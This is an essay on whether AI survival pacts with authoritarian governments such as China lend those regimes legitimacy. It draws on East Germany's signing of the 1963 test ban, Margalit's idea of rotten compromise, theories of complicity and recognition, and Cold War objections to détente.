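# Do AI safety agreements with authoritarian governments legitimize them?

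## What it means for a treaty to legitimize a government

An AI survival pact is an agreement between states limited to preventing catastrophe from artificial intelligence, such as humans losing control of an AI system or someone using one to kill on a mass scale. A pact between the leading AI powers needs the signature of the Chinese government, which is a one-party dictatorship. Defenders think this is tolerable because the parties would be agreeing on little more than survival. Critics answer that a treaty with the United States on such an important technology would also help the Communist Party tell its citizens that the world accepts its right to rule them. Opponents of détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension from about 1969 to 1979, made the same argument against arms control with the Soviet Union.

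Most proposed AI safety agreements with authoritarian governments are thin, meaning they rest on a minimal shared interest and set no terms for how the parties govern. Such a deal is possible only because it is thin, but critics dislike that a dictatorship can sign it without promising anything to its own people.

### Three things "legitimize" can mean

People on both sides of this debate use "legitimize" to make three different claims, and much of their disagreement comes from switching between them.

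Normative legitimacy is a government's actual moral right to rule, and no treaty can supply it. Philosophers disagree about whether this right comes from consent, fair elections, respect for basic rights, or the good a government does, but all of these concern a government's relationship with the people it rules. Signing a treaty with a foreign government changes none of them. If keeping people alive earns a government some of its right to rule, then honoring an AI safety treaty might earn it a little. But a government that restrained its own AI laboratories without a treaty would earn just as much.

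Recognition is the legal act by which one state accepts another as a state, or a body as its government. A treaty may do this expressly, or by implication when governments that have had no official dealings sign something that only states sign. A treaty between the United States and China would not raise this question, because the United States recognized the People's Republic in 1979, but it could matter for other signatories. The United States does not recognize North Korea, and China does not recognize Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A state can also recognize a government but refuse to recognize one of its acts, as the United States did for decades with the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states.

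Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among citizens, elites or foreigners, that a government has the right to rule. A treaty might strengthen that belief. This is the sense in which the critics' charge is worth debating, and it makes the charge a factual claim that could be true of some agreements but not others.

External legitimation is a ruler's use of foreign meetings, agreements and roles to support a claim to rule at home. *Even sovereignist rulers need foreign friends* (Corda and Casiraghi, 2026) describes how it works. A leader meets a foreign counterpart, signs a deal or mediates a dispute, and state media report it. The audience at home is supposed to infer that they should accept the leader because the outside world does. The deal need not bring any money, because its purpose is to create an image of foreign acceptance. The paper's example is Pope Francis's 2015 visit to Kenya,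 which the local press treated as a triumph for President Uhuru Kenyatta. A leader who expects a meeting to look bad at home sends a junior official or keeps the meeting quiet.

External legitimation is different from recognition. Foreign governments control recognition, but the ruler controls how state television presents a handshake with a foreign leader. That handshake can be useful to a government whether every other country recognizes it or none does.

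The main evidence in Corda and Casiraghi is a count of diplomatic visits by African leaders from 1990 to 2022. Leaders who talked most about national sovereignty moved away from the former colonial power, but they kept up with other partners and did not cut back on foreign engagement overall. That is good evidence that very different kinds of rulers value these visits. It doesn't show whether the visits persuade the public, because a count of visits measures only the ruler's effort. The article also describes a defensive version of the practice, in which a government rallies support by presenting a foreign power as a threat. A refusal to sign a pact can therefore also be used to win support at home.

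### East Germany and the 1963 test ban

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It was a thin agreement in the sense above, because it dealt with explosions and fallout and not with any party's form of government. It was also open to all states, which raised the question of how to treat the German Democratic Republic, or East Germany, the communist regime in the former Soviet occupation zone. No government outside the communist world recognized it as a state.

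West Germany claimed to speak for all Germans. *Germany's Cold War* (Gray, 2003) traces its worldwide campaign from 1949 to 1969 to defend that claim by isolating East Germany. West Germany treated it as an unfriendly act when a country with which it had diplomatic relations opened relations with East Germany too, and in January 1963 it broke off relations with Cuba for doing so. It also objected to smaller things, and protested when Austria let the East German airline fly regularly to Vienna. In December 1963, the Belgian foreign ministry apologized because its embassy in Warsaw had invited the East German ambassador to a reception.

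In its note to Cuba, West Germany mixed all the senses of legitimacy together. It said that East Germany was not a state in international law and that its rulers had no support from the people and survived by force. Gerhard Schröder, the West German foreign minister, was more exact about the political danger when he spoke to the Bundestag in 1963, and his worry was about morale as much as law. He said that countries that dealt with East Germany would "legitimize a little on the side" a second German voice. The people in the East would suffer for it, he said, because they knew that their fate depended on West Germany remaining the voice of the whole country.

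The test ban alarmed the West German government. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that signing the same document as the Soviet zone might amount to recognizing it, according to the summary of the Wilson Center's *US Embassy Bonn Airgram A-250 to State Department* (1963). There was talk at the time of pairing the test ban with an East-West non-aggression pact, and Schröder had already warned Washington that such a pact must not further stabilize the division of Germany, according to an editor's note to Adenauer's *Letter From Chancellor Adenauer to President Kennedy*.

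Washington wanted East Germany bound by the test ban, since a ban covering only governments that everybody recognized would have left gaps. The negotiators spent much of 25 July on how to bind a government without recognizing it. Harriman's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* gives the American negotiator's account of a private meeting with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, and Lord Hailsham for Britain. The dispute that afternoon was over Taiwan. Gromyko refused to sign anything that might acknowledge the government of Chiang Kai-shek, and he saw the American draft letter on who could join as an attempt to extract "indirect recognition of legitimacy" for it. Adenauer was making nearly the same objection about East Germany.

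Harriman and Gromyko took back their letters and worked toward an unwritten understanding. Each side could refuse the papers of a government it did not recognize, and neither would publicly challenge the other for accepting them. When Gromyko raised East Germany as a hypothetical case, Harriman interrupted to say that the United States wanted East Germany to join the treaty, but that its joining would not affect the question of recognition.

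The text of the treaty allowed this. Article III, as printed in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, opened the treaty to "all States" and named three depositary governments: the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. A depositary keeps the treaty and receives other countries' signatures and ratifications. Treaties normally have only one, which in this case would have had to accept East Germany's signature on everyone's behalf or refuse it. With three, East Germany could sign in Moscow, and Washington and London could ignore the signature.

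Of the 105 signatories besides the original parties, 80 signed in all three capitals, according to Schwelb's *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (1964). Chiang's government signed only in Washington, and East Germany only in Moscow, where its foreign minister, Lothar Bolz, signed on 8 August. When the Soviet government circulated its list of signatories, Britain returned a note declining to accept the East German entry, as the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *E. Germany Rejected* (1963), and the United States did the same.

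The Kennedy administration repeatedly said that joining a treaty with East Germany did not mean recognizing it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 12 August that recognition depends on intent, that the United States did not intend to recognize East Germany, and that taking part in a multilateral treaty could not change that. He added that Washington kept the right to object if East Germany later tried to vote or attend a conference under the treaty. Time's *Cold War* reported that President Kennedy tried to calm Bonn by pointing out that the United States and communist China had both signed the agreement on Laos without recognizing each other. Kennedy's (1963) *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* also stated that the treaty "in no way changes the status of the authorities in East Germany."

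This argument had a weak point, because Rusk also told the senators that East Germany, by signing in Moscow, had committed itself to obey the treaty. Schwelb reports that Georg Schwarzenberger, a professor of international law in London, replied that the Western governments "cannot have it both ways." Either East Germany was not a state for the purposes of the treaty and could not be bound by it, or it was bound and had, for those purposes at least, rights and duties under international law. His logic seems right, but having rights and duties under one treaty is much less than being recognized as a state, and on the question of recognition most lawyers agreed with Kennedy. *Die Beteiligung an multilateralen Konferenzen, Verträgen und internationalen Organisationen* (Alexy, 1966), a German study of whether taking part in treaties, conferences and organizations implies recognition, found that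 scholars agreed almost unanimously that sitting at a conference with an unrecognized regime does not recognize it. The Swiss government, which had no stake in the German dispute, told its parliament that the same was true of joining a multilateral treaty.

Bonn agreed to sign once it had these assurances. It had some leverage, since Kennedy and his advisers were discussing how a West German refusal would affect the Senate debate on the day of the signing in Moscow, according to the JFK Library's description of the tape *Germany and Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). A week later, the West German cabinet accepted the treaty on condition that the United States provide guarantees against any boost to East German recognition. West Germany signed in all three capitals on 19 August, declaring that it recognized no state or government it had not recognized before and that no treaty relations would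 arise with the East. In Moscow, the West German envoy was invited to speak but said that he had nothing to say. He then shook hands with a Soviet official and later joined the toasts, the Press reported in *W. Germany Signs Pact* (1963).

East Germany gained very little in law from the treaty. No Western government recognized it because of the treaty, and after December 1963 its parliament, the Volkskammer, was still asking for admission to the United Nations, or at least an observer seat. The treaty also did not end West Germany's campaign to isolate it. Gray argues that West Germany gave up the campaign because its own priorities had changed, and both German states entered the United Nations only in 1973. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Test Ban Treaty* listed them on adjacent lines that year, but the dispute over recognition had already ended.

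East Germany's signature still had some significance. Biewer and John (1978), in *Dokumente zur Deutschlandpolitik*, an official collection of documents on the German question, single out the test ban as the first East-West agreement that East Germany had co-signed. Alexy explains that a regime in that position hopes to get around governments that refuse to recognize it by repeatedly taking part on equal terms, until its position is close to that of a recognized state. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the method available again by using the same three depositaries, and East Germany printed the clause in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1968).

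The East German government could claim more at home than it had gained in law. On 14 November 1963 its Council of Ministers told the Volkskammer that East Germany had been among the first to sign, that Bonn's attempt to discriminate against it had failed, and that it was an equal member of the treaty with all the resulting rights and duties. The Council was claiming both foreign acceptance and foreign hostility. The American and British notes refusing East Germany's signature did not weaken this account, and if anything helped it by giving the government foreign opponents to blame.

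A speech to a parliament that the ruling party controlled is evidence that the government sought external legitimation, but not that East Germans thought better of the government for joining the test ban. Harriman had told Gromyko that joining would not enhance a regime, since its standing, whatever it was, did not depend on joining. He was probably close to right about the test ban. Soviet troops and a two-year-old wall kept the East German government in place, and signing the treaty can hardly have made it much more secure.

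Lawyers can therefore draft a treaty to control legal recognition in several ways. Naming three depositaries was one. Schwelb notes another in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which let a state outside the United Nations join only if it was invited with the consent of every original party. In Berlin, at the end of 1963, officials from the two halves of the city agreed on passes for Christmas visits in a document recording that they could not agree on what to call each other's places and offices. No such clause controls what a government says about its signature afterward, but foreign governments do control some of the material it can use. Two technical officials signing in Geneva would give Chinese state television less to work with than two presidents signing in Beijing.

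### How a pact could change a regime's hold on power

Critics fear that a pact would entrench a regime, making it harder to remove or reform. Some defenders hope that a pact could constrain the regime by making repression harder or opposition easier. Both claims depend on how the regime would have fared without the pact, which nobody can observe, so the evidence has to come from indirect comparisons. A pact could have either effect in at least five ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

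1. Prestige at home. State media present the pact as a foreign endorsement, and citizens or officials come to believe more firmly in the regime's right to rule. Heavy coverage proves only that the regime tried. Better evidence would be opinion surveys from before and after the signing, using methods that let people answer without fear of the police, or a comparison of rulers who got the ceremony with similar rulers who did not, such as researchers have made for meetings with US presidents.

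2. A signal of stability to opponents. A general or a dissident who watches a great power sign a long-term agreement may conclude that the regime will last and that no help is coming from abroad. This can happen even if they think the regime has no right to rule, which is why it is worth keeping apart from prestige. The evidence would be fewer coups, defections and protests after the signing, together with testimony from opponents that the agreement changed their plans. The timing needs care: if the opposition had already collapsed, the regime's stability may have won it the pact.

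3. Material benefits. A pact may come with trade, technology or relief from sanctions. Budgets and trade figures would show how much arrived, and the more telling question is who received it, since money for the security police has different effects from money for hospitals. A regime that grew stronger because Washington relaxed its controls on chip exports would have grown just as strong if Washington had relaxed them without a treaty. The treaty itself deserves the blame only if the concession was part of its price.

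4. New powers of control. To enforce an AI pact a government might have to license developers, inspect data centers and track who owns the most powerful chips. A dictatorship could turn such powers on people who pose no catastrophic risk to anyone. The evidence would be laws and agencies set up in the pact's name, followed by cases against journalists, private firms or critics. It also matters what the regime could do before. Where the police already read everyone's messages, a pact might hand them a better excuse without adding much to their reach.

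5. New grounds for citizens' complaints. A government that signs a promise gives its own people a text to quote back at it. The effect should be strongest where the agreement has a rights clause, a provision that commits the parties on how they treat their citizens, but a thin agreement may offer something too. An engineer who reports a hidden AI project, for instance, could point to the government's own signature. The evidence would be petitions and court cases that cite the agreement, and monitoring groups, in which citizens record their own government's breaches of an international commitment. Those show that people used the text. To show that it constrained the regime, one would also need to find something that ignoring them cost it, such as a prisoner it had to release or a foreign benefit it lost.

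## Munich and Yalta: when a compromise with a tyranny is wrong

It might be right to sign an AI survival pact even if it strengthened the Chinese Communist Party at home, if it prevented something much worse. Avishai Margalit, an Israeli philosopher who helped found the peace movement Peace Now, wrote *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) about moral choices of this kind. In the lectures from which the book grew, *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, Margalit (2006) mostly favors compromise. He thinks an unjust peace can be worth having, and that a government may give up a good deal of justice to get one.

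Margalit's exception is the rotten compromise, an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. Cruelty means a pattern of willfully causing pain and distress, and humiliation means treating people as if they were not human. He calls a regime inhuman if it combines the two, and notes that the people who suffer under it usually have no part in the negotiation.

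He thinks governments must avoid such compromises "come what may." In his view, morality is about how people should treat each other simply because they are human. A regime that denies some people's humanity attacks the basis of morality, so helping to set one up or keep it going is worse than an ordinary injustice, which a government can weigh against the value of peace.

### Munich, Stalin and Yalta

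At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, a German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. In return, Hitler promised to make no more territorial demands, but German troops occupied Prague less than six months later.

Margalit thinks the Munich agreement was rotten because Hitler signed it, not because of its terms. He calls Nazism "radical evil," meaning that it rejected the idea of a shared humanity. If Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of the Weimar Republic, had made the same demand in the name of three million Sudeten Germans and their right to self-determination, it would have been a moral argument, even if a flawed one. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, sincerely wanted peace, and trusting Hitler was a blunder but not in itself a sin.

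This verdict fits badly with his definition, which is about what an agreement does, not who signs it. Laure Gillot-Assayag, in Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise*, partly reconciles the two by pointing out that the transfer of the Sudetenland strengthened the Nazi regime. But then the agreement's terms matter, since Czechoslovakia's border defenses were worth far more to Hitler than a minor treaty would have been. Anyone who compares a survival pact to Munich should therefore either say what Beijing would get that resembles the Sudetenland or argue that the Chinese government is so evil that nobody should sign anything with it.

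Margalit doesn't apply that standard to every murderous government. He thinks Churchill was right to ally Britain with Stalin in June 1941, although Stalin had by then killed far more people than Hitler. The philosopher John Gray, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, quotes its figures of some six million dead in the famine of 1932–33 and 700,000 in the Great Purge. Margalit defends the alliance by arguing that Stalinism kept, in a perverse form, the vision of a classless society for all of humanity, while Nazism divided people into races and excluded some of them from morality altogether.

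Gray disagrees. Lenin wrote of cleaning Russia of "vermin" and ordered the hanging of kulaks, the better-off peasants, and the internment of priests. Gray takes this as a denial that morality applied to them, and concludes that Churchill faced two radical evils and chose the lesser. David Runciman, who teaches politics at Cambridge, makes a related objection in The National's *Let's not make a deal* that if good intentions count for this much, even the nastiest rulers can say they meant well. Gray's explanation seems better. The alliance was right because it helped defeat Hitler, and one can believe that without admiring Stalin's ideals. A defender of a pact with Beijing can likewise argue for it on the basis of its results, without admiring the Chinese government's ideals.

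Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin met at Yalta, in Crimea, in February 1945 to decide the future of Germany and the borders of Eastern Europe. "Yalta" later became shorthand for the betrayal of Eastern Europe. Critics of the 1975 Helsinki agreement used it that way, and in 2005 President George W. Bush compared Yalta to Munich (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). Margalit also condemns Yalta, because it accepted Stalin's cruel and humiliating rule over Eastern Europe. Gray agrees but admits that Soviet troops already held Poland and that the Allies could not have changed that.

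Margalit's other charge concerns the more than two million displaced people under Allied control whom British and American forces sent to the Soviet Union against their will from 1945 to 1947. Some had collaborated with the Nazis, but most were Soviet soldiers whom the Germans had captured, and some had never been Soviet citizens. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, argued that returning them was necessary to get Allied prisoners home safely and to stay on good terms with Moscow. Margalit replies that there is "not a shred of evidence" that the Soviets threatened reprisals against the roughly 25,000 British and American prisoners they held, or that refusing would have ended the alliance.

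The forced return of prisoners is a much stronger charge against Yalta than the concession of Poland. Stalin would have held Poland without an agreement, but he needed British and American soldiers to hand over the prisoners.

### Would a survival pact be rotten?

Many repressive governments are not inhuman in Margalit's sense. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a 2009 Carnegie Council talk about the book, he declined to call Iran's clerical government inhuman, though he thought it might be about to become so. North Korea presumably qualifies. The strongest argument for including China would be the mass internment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

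If China does qualify, the next question is whether a pact that leaves its government unchanged "maintains" that government. Margalit says that even negotiating with a regime confers some legitimacy on it. If that is enough to maintain the regime, then, as the review in Commonweal points out, his rule forbids every agreement with an inhuman government, including the alliance with Stalin that he defends. That alliance also gave Stalin much more than legitimacy, since it helped him survive a German invasion. So "maintain" has to mean something narrower than "strengthen."

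Margalit's discussion of slavery and the US Constitution suggests what it could mean for an agreement to maintain a cruel regime. In the lectures he asked whether the framers could have believed in good faith that the Union would help to end slavery, and he thought the Union had probably undermined slavery more than it maintained it. By 2009 he was harsher, calling slavery a "cockroach in the soup," a part so bad that it ruins the whole, and the clause ordering the return of escaped slaves "particularly hideous." The worst part of the Yalta agreement was also an obligation to send people back. On this reading, an agreement maintains a cruel regime when it commits outsiders to help with the cruelty. A clause requiring the United States to return Chinese engineers who had fled with news of a secret AI project would do that, but a cap on the size of AI training runs would not.

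Margalit also warns against agreeing "even passively" to maintain such a regime, so a promise to stop criticizing repression would be suspect. He might object to it even as a temporary concession, because he rejects bargains that leave people under systematic cruelty for a generation in the hope that their children will live better. He allows such a bargain only if nothing else would prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation.

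The ban is less absolute than "come what may" suggests. Near the end of his first lecture, Margalit called that phrase an overstatement and allowed a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. Taken literally, this exception might cover a compromise to stop terrorists from using AI to make a plague, but not one to stop an AI system from killing everyone out of indifference, since nobody would be acting cruelly. Margalit's reasons, however, support an exception for mass death too, because he wants to protect the morality that people owe each other, which can't survive if everyone is dead. When he was asked in 2009 about nuclear-armed inhuman regimes, he said that a deal might be acceptable if their weapons amounted to coercion, and that he could only judge case by case.

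*Political compromise and dirty hands* (2022) calls a compromise "dirty" when leaders ought to make it despite the wrong in it, and a pact that needed Margalit's exception would be dirty in this sense. But Eden also thought his deal was necessary. A government that accepts a bad clause to prevent a catastrophe should have evidence that the pact would reduce the danger and that the other side would not have signed without the clause.

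Kirshner (2018) instead criticizes Margalit for treating compromises between leaders as if their citizens had made them. Chinese citizens cannot vote on a treaty, so President Xi's signature is poor evidence of what they would accept. This matters little for a bare promise not to build something that might kill everyone, because almost any citizen would want that. It matters more if the treaty also introduces licensing and surveillance.

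### Complicity as a matter of degree

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a contribution, large or small, to someone else's wrongdoing, rather than looking for a line that nobody may cross. The contributor need not share the wrongdoer's aims. But involvement that could make no causal difference is not complicity, as their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), explains. A pact that had no effect on repression would not make its other signatories complicit, even if signing it looked bad.

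Their formula for blame, as given in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a guide to the book, is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness refers to how bad the wrong itself is, not how wicked the person who commits it is. This is nearly the reverse of Margalit's approach to Munich. Badness also covers only the wrong that the pact contributes to. The internments in Xinjiang are terrible, but they would not count against a pact that did not make them easier to carry out.

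Responsibility depends on whether someone acts voluntarily and knows, or should have known, that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. An American president could hardly claim not to know about repression in China, but could claim to have acted under some compulsion if there was no other way to prevent a catastrophe.

Contribution has several parts. The first is centrality, which Lepora and Goodin define as the share of possible routes to the wrong, weighted by probability, to which the contribution is essential. If there were a hundred equally likely ways for the Party to go on jailing its critics, and the pact were essential to two of them, its centrality would be 0.02. Nobody can measure the real figure, but the Party built its police state without an AI treaty, so the prestige of signing one is probably essential to few of these routes.

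Proximity is the number of steps between the contribution and the wrong. A flattering news report is many steps from anyone's imprisonment, while a register of AI developers that the police can search is very close to it. Reversibility matters because Washington could leave a treaty but could not take back monitoring equipment it had handed over. Timing matters too, since a new treaty cannot contribute to old crimes, though it may encourage new ones if rulers conclude that nobody objects. The last two parts are whether the contributor helped to plan the wrong and how readily it went along with the wrongdoer's plan. American negotiators would be more to blame on the first if they helped design a Chinese system for watching programmers, and on the second if they dropped sanctions on police officials because Beijing asked.

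Shared purpose should be close to zero, because the two governments' common aim is survival. That removes only the second half of the sum, so a government with good intentions can still deserve blame.

In the book's case study of refugee camps after the 1994 Rwandan genocide, the army that had committed the genocide took control of camps in neighboring countries and used the refugees as human shields. Aid agencies could reach the refugees only by dealing with that army, and their recognition and supplies made it stronger. The UN refugee agency even had militia leaders draw up the lists of who would get food. Lepora and Goodin conclude that the agencies were complicit but were still right to give medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic. The most damaging contribution came earlier, when the camps opened without separating soldiers from civilians. The equivalent mistake in a pact would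 be to let China's Ministry of State Security decide which AI developers are dangerous.

Hugo Slim, who works on humanitarian ethics at Oxford, says in his review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin, that some readers may find this approach too consequentialist. A survival pact illustrates the concern, because if the alternative really is human extinction, almost any amount of complicity is worth accepting under this formula. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing between two drafts of a pact than for deciding whether to have one.

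### Buchanan on the powers that recognition gives

Recognition gives a state the power to make treaties and enforce rules in its territory, and the right to keep its borders and run its internal affairs without interference. In *Recognitional legitimacy and the state system* (1999), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that other states should grant these powers only to entities that meet minimal standards of justice, including some form of democracy. According to Naticchia's *Recognizing States and Governments* (2005), the reasoning is that anyone who gives an unjust ruler these powers becomes an accomplice in what he does with them.

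A treaty between the United States and China would not grant China these powers, because it already has them. Buchanan's later book, *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination*, also applies his standard only to future acts of recognition. Naticchia objects that this lets very unjust states keep all their powers while denying the same powers to newcomers that may be better. Taiwan, a democracy that most states do not recognize, is a good example.

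Naticchia would instead recognize a state whenever cooperating with it is the best way to promote peace and justice. He notes that Buchanan's original standard would have kept Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria from helping to enforce UN sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Egypt and Israel both failed the standard when they made peace in 1978–79. An AI pact open only to just governments would have the same problem, because it would exclude China.

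Buchanan's argument has more force where a treaty gives a government something new, as it would if it came with recognition of North Korea or gave Beijing a permanent veto in an international AI agency. *Justice and Recognizing the Rights of States* suggests "unbundling" the rights of states so that each gets separate moral scrutiny. This seems the most sensible way to apply Buchanan's concern to a treaty. Other governments could accept China's power to bind itself to limits on AI without granting it any new protection from criticism of how it treats its citizens.

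### What a defensible pact would need

To satisfy Margalit, negotiators would have to leave out any clause that made other countries return fugitives, help the Chinese police or keep quiet about repression. They would not have to ask for reforms.

Lepora and Goodin's approach would require negotiators to list the ways the pact could help the police and remove as many as they could before signing, without making the pact useless. For instance, inspectors could count chips without collecting the names of everyone who uses them, and monitoring powers could expire unless the parties renewed them.

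Only Buchanan's view gives a reason to demand a rights clause, and only if the pact would give Beijing a new power. If Beijing refused to sign on those terms, negotiators could withhold the new power and keep the limits on AI. If Beijing would not accept the limits without the new power, Naticchia's view would support granting it, as long as the pact did more for peace and justice than no pact would.

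## The charge against détente, 1972 to 1976

In Moscow on 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements, known together as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Three days later they signed a declaration of Basic Principles for relations between their countries. Neither the agreements nor the declaration required the Soviet government to treat its own citizens differently, and over the next four years this became one of the main complaints against détente.

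### What Nixon and Brezhnev signed

The ABM Treaty, one half of SALT I, limited defenses against ballistic missiles. Its preamble, reprinted in Russian Life's *1972 ABM Treaty* (2012), starts from the premise that nuclear war "would have devastating consequences for all mankind," and the two governments needed to agree on little else.

The other half was a five-year freeze on offensive missiles, whose text is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972). Both governments promised not to start building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. They also capped submarine missile launchers at 710 on 44 modern submarines for the United States and 950 on 62 for the Soviet Union. Each side would monitor the other with its own satellites and similar means, and neither would interfere with that monitoring or deliberately hide its missiles.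 The agreement is very thin, with no rights clause and not even a requirement that the Soviet Union admit inspectors.

The Basic Principles were vaguer than SALT I and went further. Malik and Bush (1972) sent the text to the UN Security Council in *Letter Dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*. The first principle is that differences in ideology and social systems are no obstacle to normal relations based on "sovereignty, equality, non-interference in internal affairs and mutual advantage." The other eleven deal with matters such as trade, science and tourism, and none mentions the rights of citizens. SALT I did not mention Soviet repression, but the Basic Principles gave Moscow a signed text to cite when it told Americans that repression was an internal matter.

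Moscow had drafted the declaration of principles, and Washington accepted it without significant changes, according to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, seems to have thought it a minor matter. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, he calls the arms agreements the summit's most important result and mentions the declaration last.

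*The Soviet Search for Recognition as a Superpower* (Pomar, Stoner and colleagues, 2024) discusses the historian Sergey Radchenko's argument that Soviet leaders from Stalin onward craved American acceptance as a legitimate great power. The Kennan Institute recounts that Brezhnev once suggested to Kissinger, during a boar hunt, that their two countries should run the world together. Kathryn Stoner, one of the reviewers, objects that Radchenko neglects domestic politics and a planned economy that could no longer keep up. Besides recognition, Brezhnev had economic reasons to sign the summit agreements, since the communiqué also promised a trade agreement and credit.

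### Sakharov's warning

Andrei Sakharov helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became the country's best-known dissident. In August 1973 a deputy prosecutor-general warned him about his meetings with foreigners, and he responded by inviting some 30 Western correspondents to his apartment. He told them that "détente without democratization," in which the West accepted the Soviet rules of the game, would be dangerous.

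His argument was mainly about material benefits. The Soviet Union had economic problems that it couldn't solve alone, and if Western trade solved them, the Soviets could concentrate on building up their strength. The rest of the world would then have disarmed in front of a closed country that was "armed to the teeth."

Efrem Yankelevich, who worked with Sakharov for many years, finds three reasons behind this view. A state that threatens its own citizens will also threaten its neighbors. Citizens with rights can keep watch on foreign policy and military spending. Free exchange of information makes it harder to prepare an attack in secret, so countries have less reason to distrust each other. If Sakharov was right, a thin agreement lacks something it needs to work.

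SALT I is some evidence against Sakharov, because both governments broadly kept to its missile limits for the full five years while the Soviet Union remained a closed dictatorship. But his point about secrecy may apply better to AI than it did to missiles, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot see what a data center is computing.

Sakharov was not against arms control. He supported détente because it reduced the risk of war, as he recalled in *Sakharov: Years in Exile*, and he believed that his own protests had helped bring about the 1963 test ban. Commentary's *My Country and the World, by Andrei D. Sakharov* reports that he put avoiding nuclear destruction ahead of everything else in international relations.

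According to an October 1973 essay in The New York Review of Books, Sakharov was so disappointed because he had expected the Kremlin to give its scientists more freedom, since it needed them to catch up with American technology, and now it could buy the technology instead. The essay added that during two years of détente the KGB, the Soviet secret police, had shut down the Chronicle of Current Events, an underground journal that recorded arrests and trials.

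The Chronicle of Current Events later resumed publication, and its *Sakharov interview and material about him in the Soviet press* (1973) describes what happened after the press conference. Forty members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed a letter condemning Sakharov's statements "against the Soviet Union's policy of détente." Newspapers printed letters from the public every day, under headlines such as "At One with the Enemy." Sakharov protested that the papers were exploiting the nation's memories of the Second World War to make him look like an advocate of another war. This is the clearest example from these years of the Soviet government using détente against a dissident, by making a critic of the terms look like an enemy of peace.

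The US National Academy of Sciences then cabled its Soviet counterpart that harassing or detaining Sakharov would severely damage scientific cooperation. Time reported that the ten-day campaign stopped abruptly after this and other protests. It resumed on 18 September over an appeal Sakharov had signed to Chile's military government. Still, the Academy's threat had some force only because the two countries had scientific cooperation to lose, which the 1972 summit had expanded.

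### Solzhenitsyn, Jackson and the captive nations

The novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, whom the Soviet government expelled in February 1974, made a more sweeping objection. In a speech to the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, on 30 June 1975 (published in *Warning to the West*), he listed the crimes the Soviet government had committed by 1933, when President Roosevelt decided that such a government deserved recognition. They included famine, hostage-taking and the destruction of every other party.

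Solzhenitsyn also condemned the wartime alliance with Stalin, which Margalit defends. He said the democracies had called in a wolf to help them against dogs. No change in a treaty's wording could meet this objection, because he was objecting to the partner. Later events couldn't prove the objection right or wrong either, but they could test his factual claim that Western capital had helped to build the Soviet police state. His example was American businessmen who had exhibited surveillance equipment in Moscow, where the KGB could copy it. That counts against selling such equipment, but SALT I involved no sales.

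Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, thought the United States was getting bad bargains, including the unequal submarine ceilings in SALT I. The ceilings made the agreement look more lopsided than it was, because they covered missile launchers but not bombers or warheads, and the United States was ahead in both. When Congress approved the agreement, it adopted Jackson's amendment asking that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. His remedy for the wider problem was linkage, which meant that Moscow would have to let people emigrate if it wanted American trade.

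The fourth group of critics were Americans with roots in the "captive nations," the countries under Soviet domination. They worried most about the Helsinki Final Act, a declaration on borders, security, trade and human rights that 35 governments were due to sign in the summer of 1975. Many feared it would recognize the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

Sixteen of their leaders met President Gerald Ford on 25 July. The official American record, *Helsinki Summit, July 20–August 8, 1975*, shows that they worried about publicity as well as law. Lev Dobriansky, a Ukrainian-American leader, predicted that Moscow would make Helsinki "a prime propaganda tool." Andras Pogany, who led a Hungarian veterans' group, told Ford that his reassurances would never get through the Iron Curtain. Aloysius Mazewski of the Polish National Alliance also had reservations, but thought it would be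 a greater catastrophe if Ford did not go to Helsinki.

These leaders were guessing at what people in Eastern Europe would conclude from the ceremony. The only firsthand account at the meeting came from Congressman Dan Rostenkowski, who had just been to Poland and said that officials and people in the street were excited that Ford was going. He had traveled there as the president's representative, so people may have told him what they thought he wanted to hear.

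### "Jerry, don't go"

*Jerry, Don't Go*, by the historian Sarah Snyder, describes how unpopular the trip was. In a sample of White House mail about the agreement, 558 letters were against it and 32 were for it. The title comes from a Wall Street Journal editorial. As quoted by the retired diplomat Yale Richmond, the editorial called the conference "purely symbolic, and the symbol is one of Soviet hegemony in Eastern Europe."

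Ronald Reagan, the former governor of California, said that Ford was putting "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations." Jackson said there were times when a president ought to stay home. George Ball, who had served in the State Department under Kennedy and Johnson, said that refraining from starting a world war over Prague was quite different from drinking toasts to the division of Europe.

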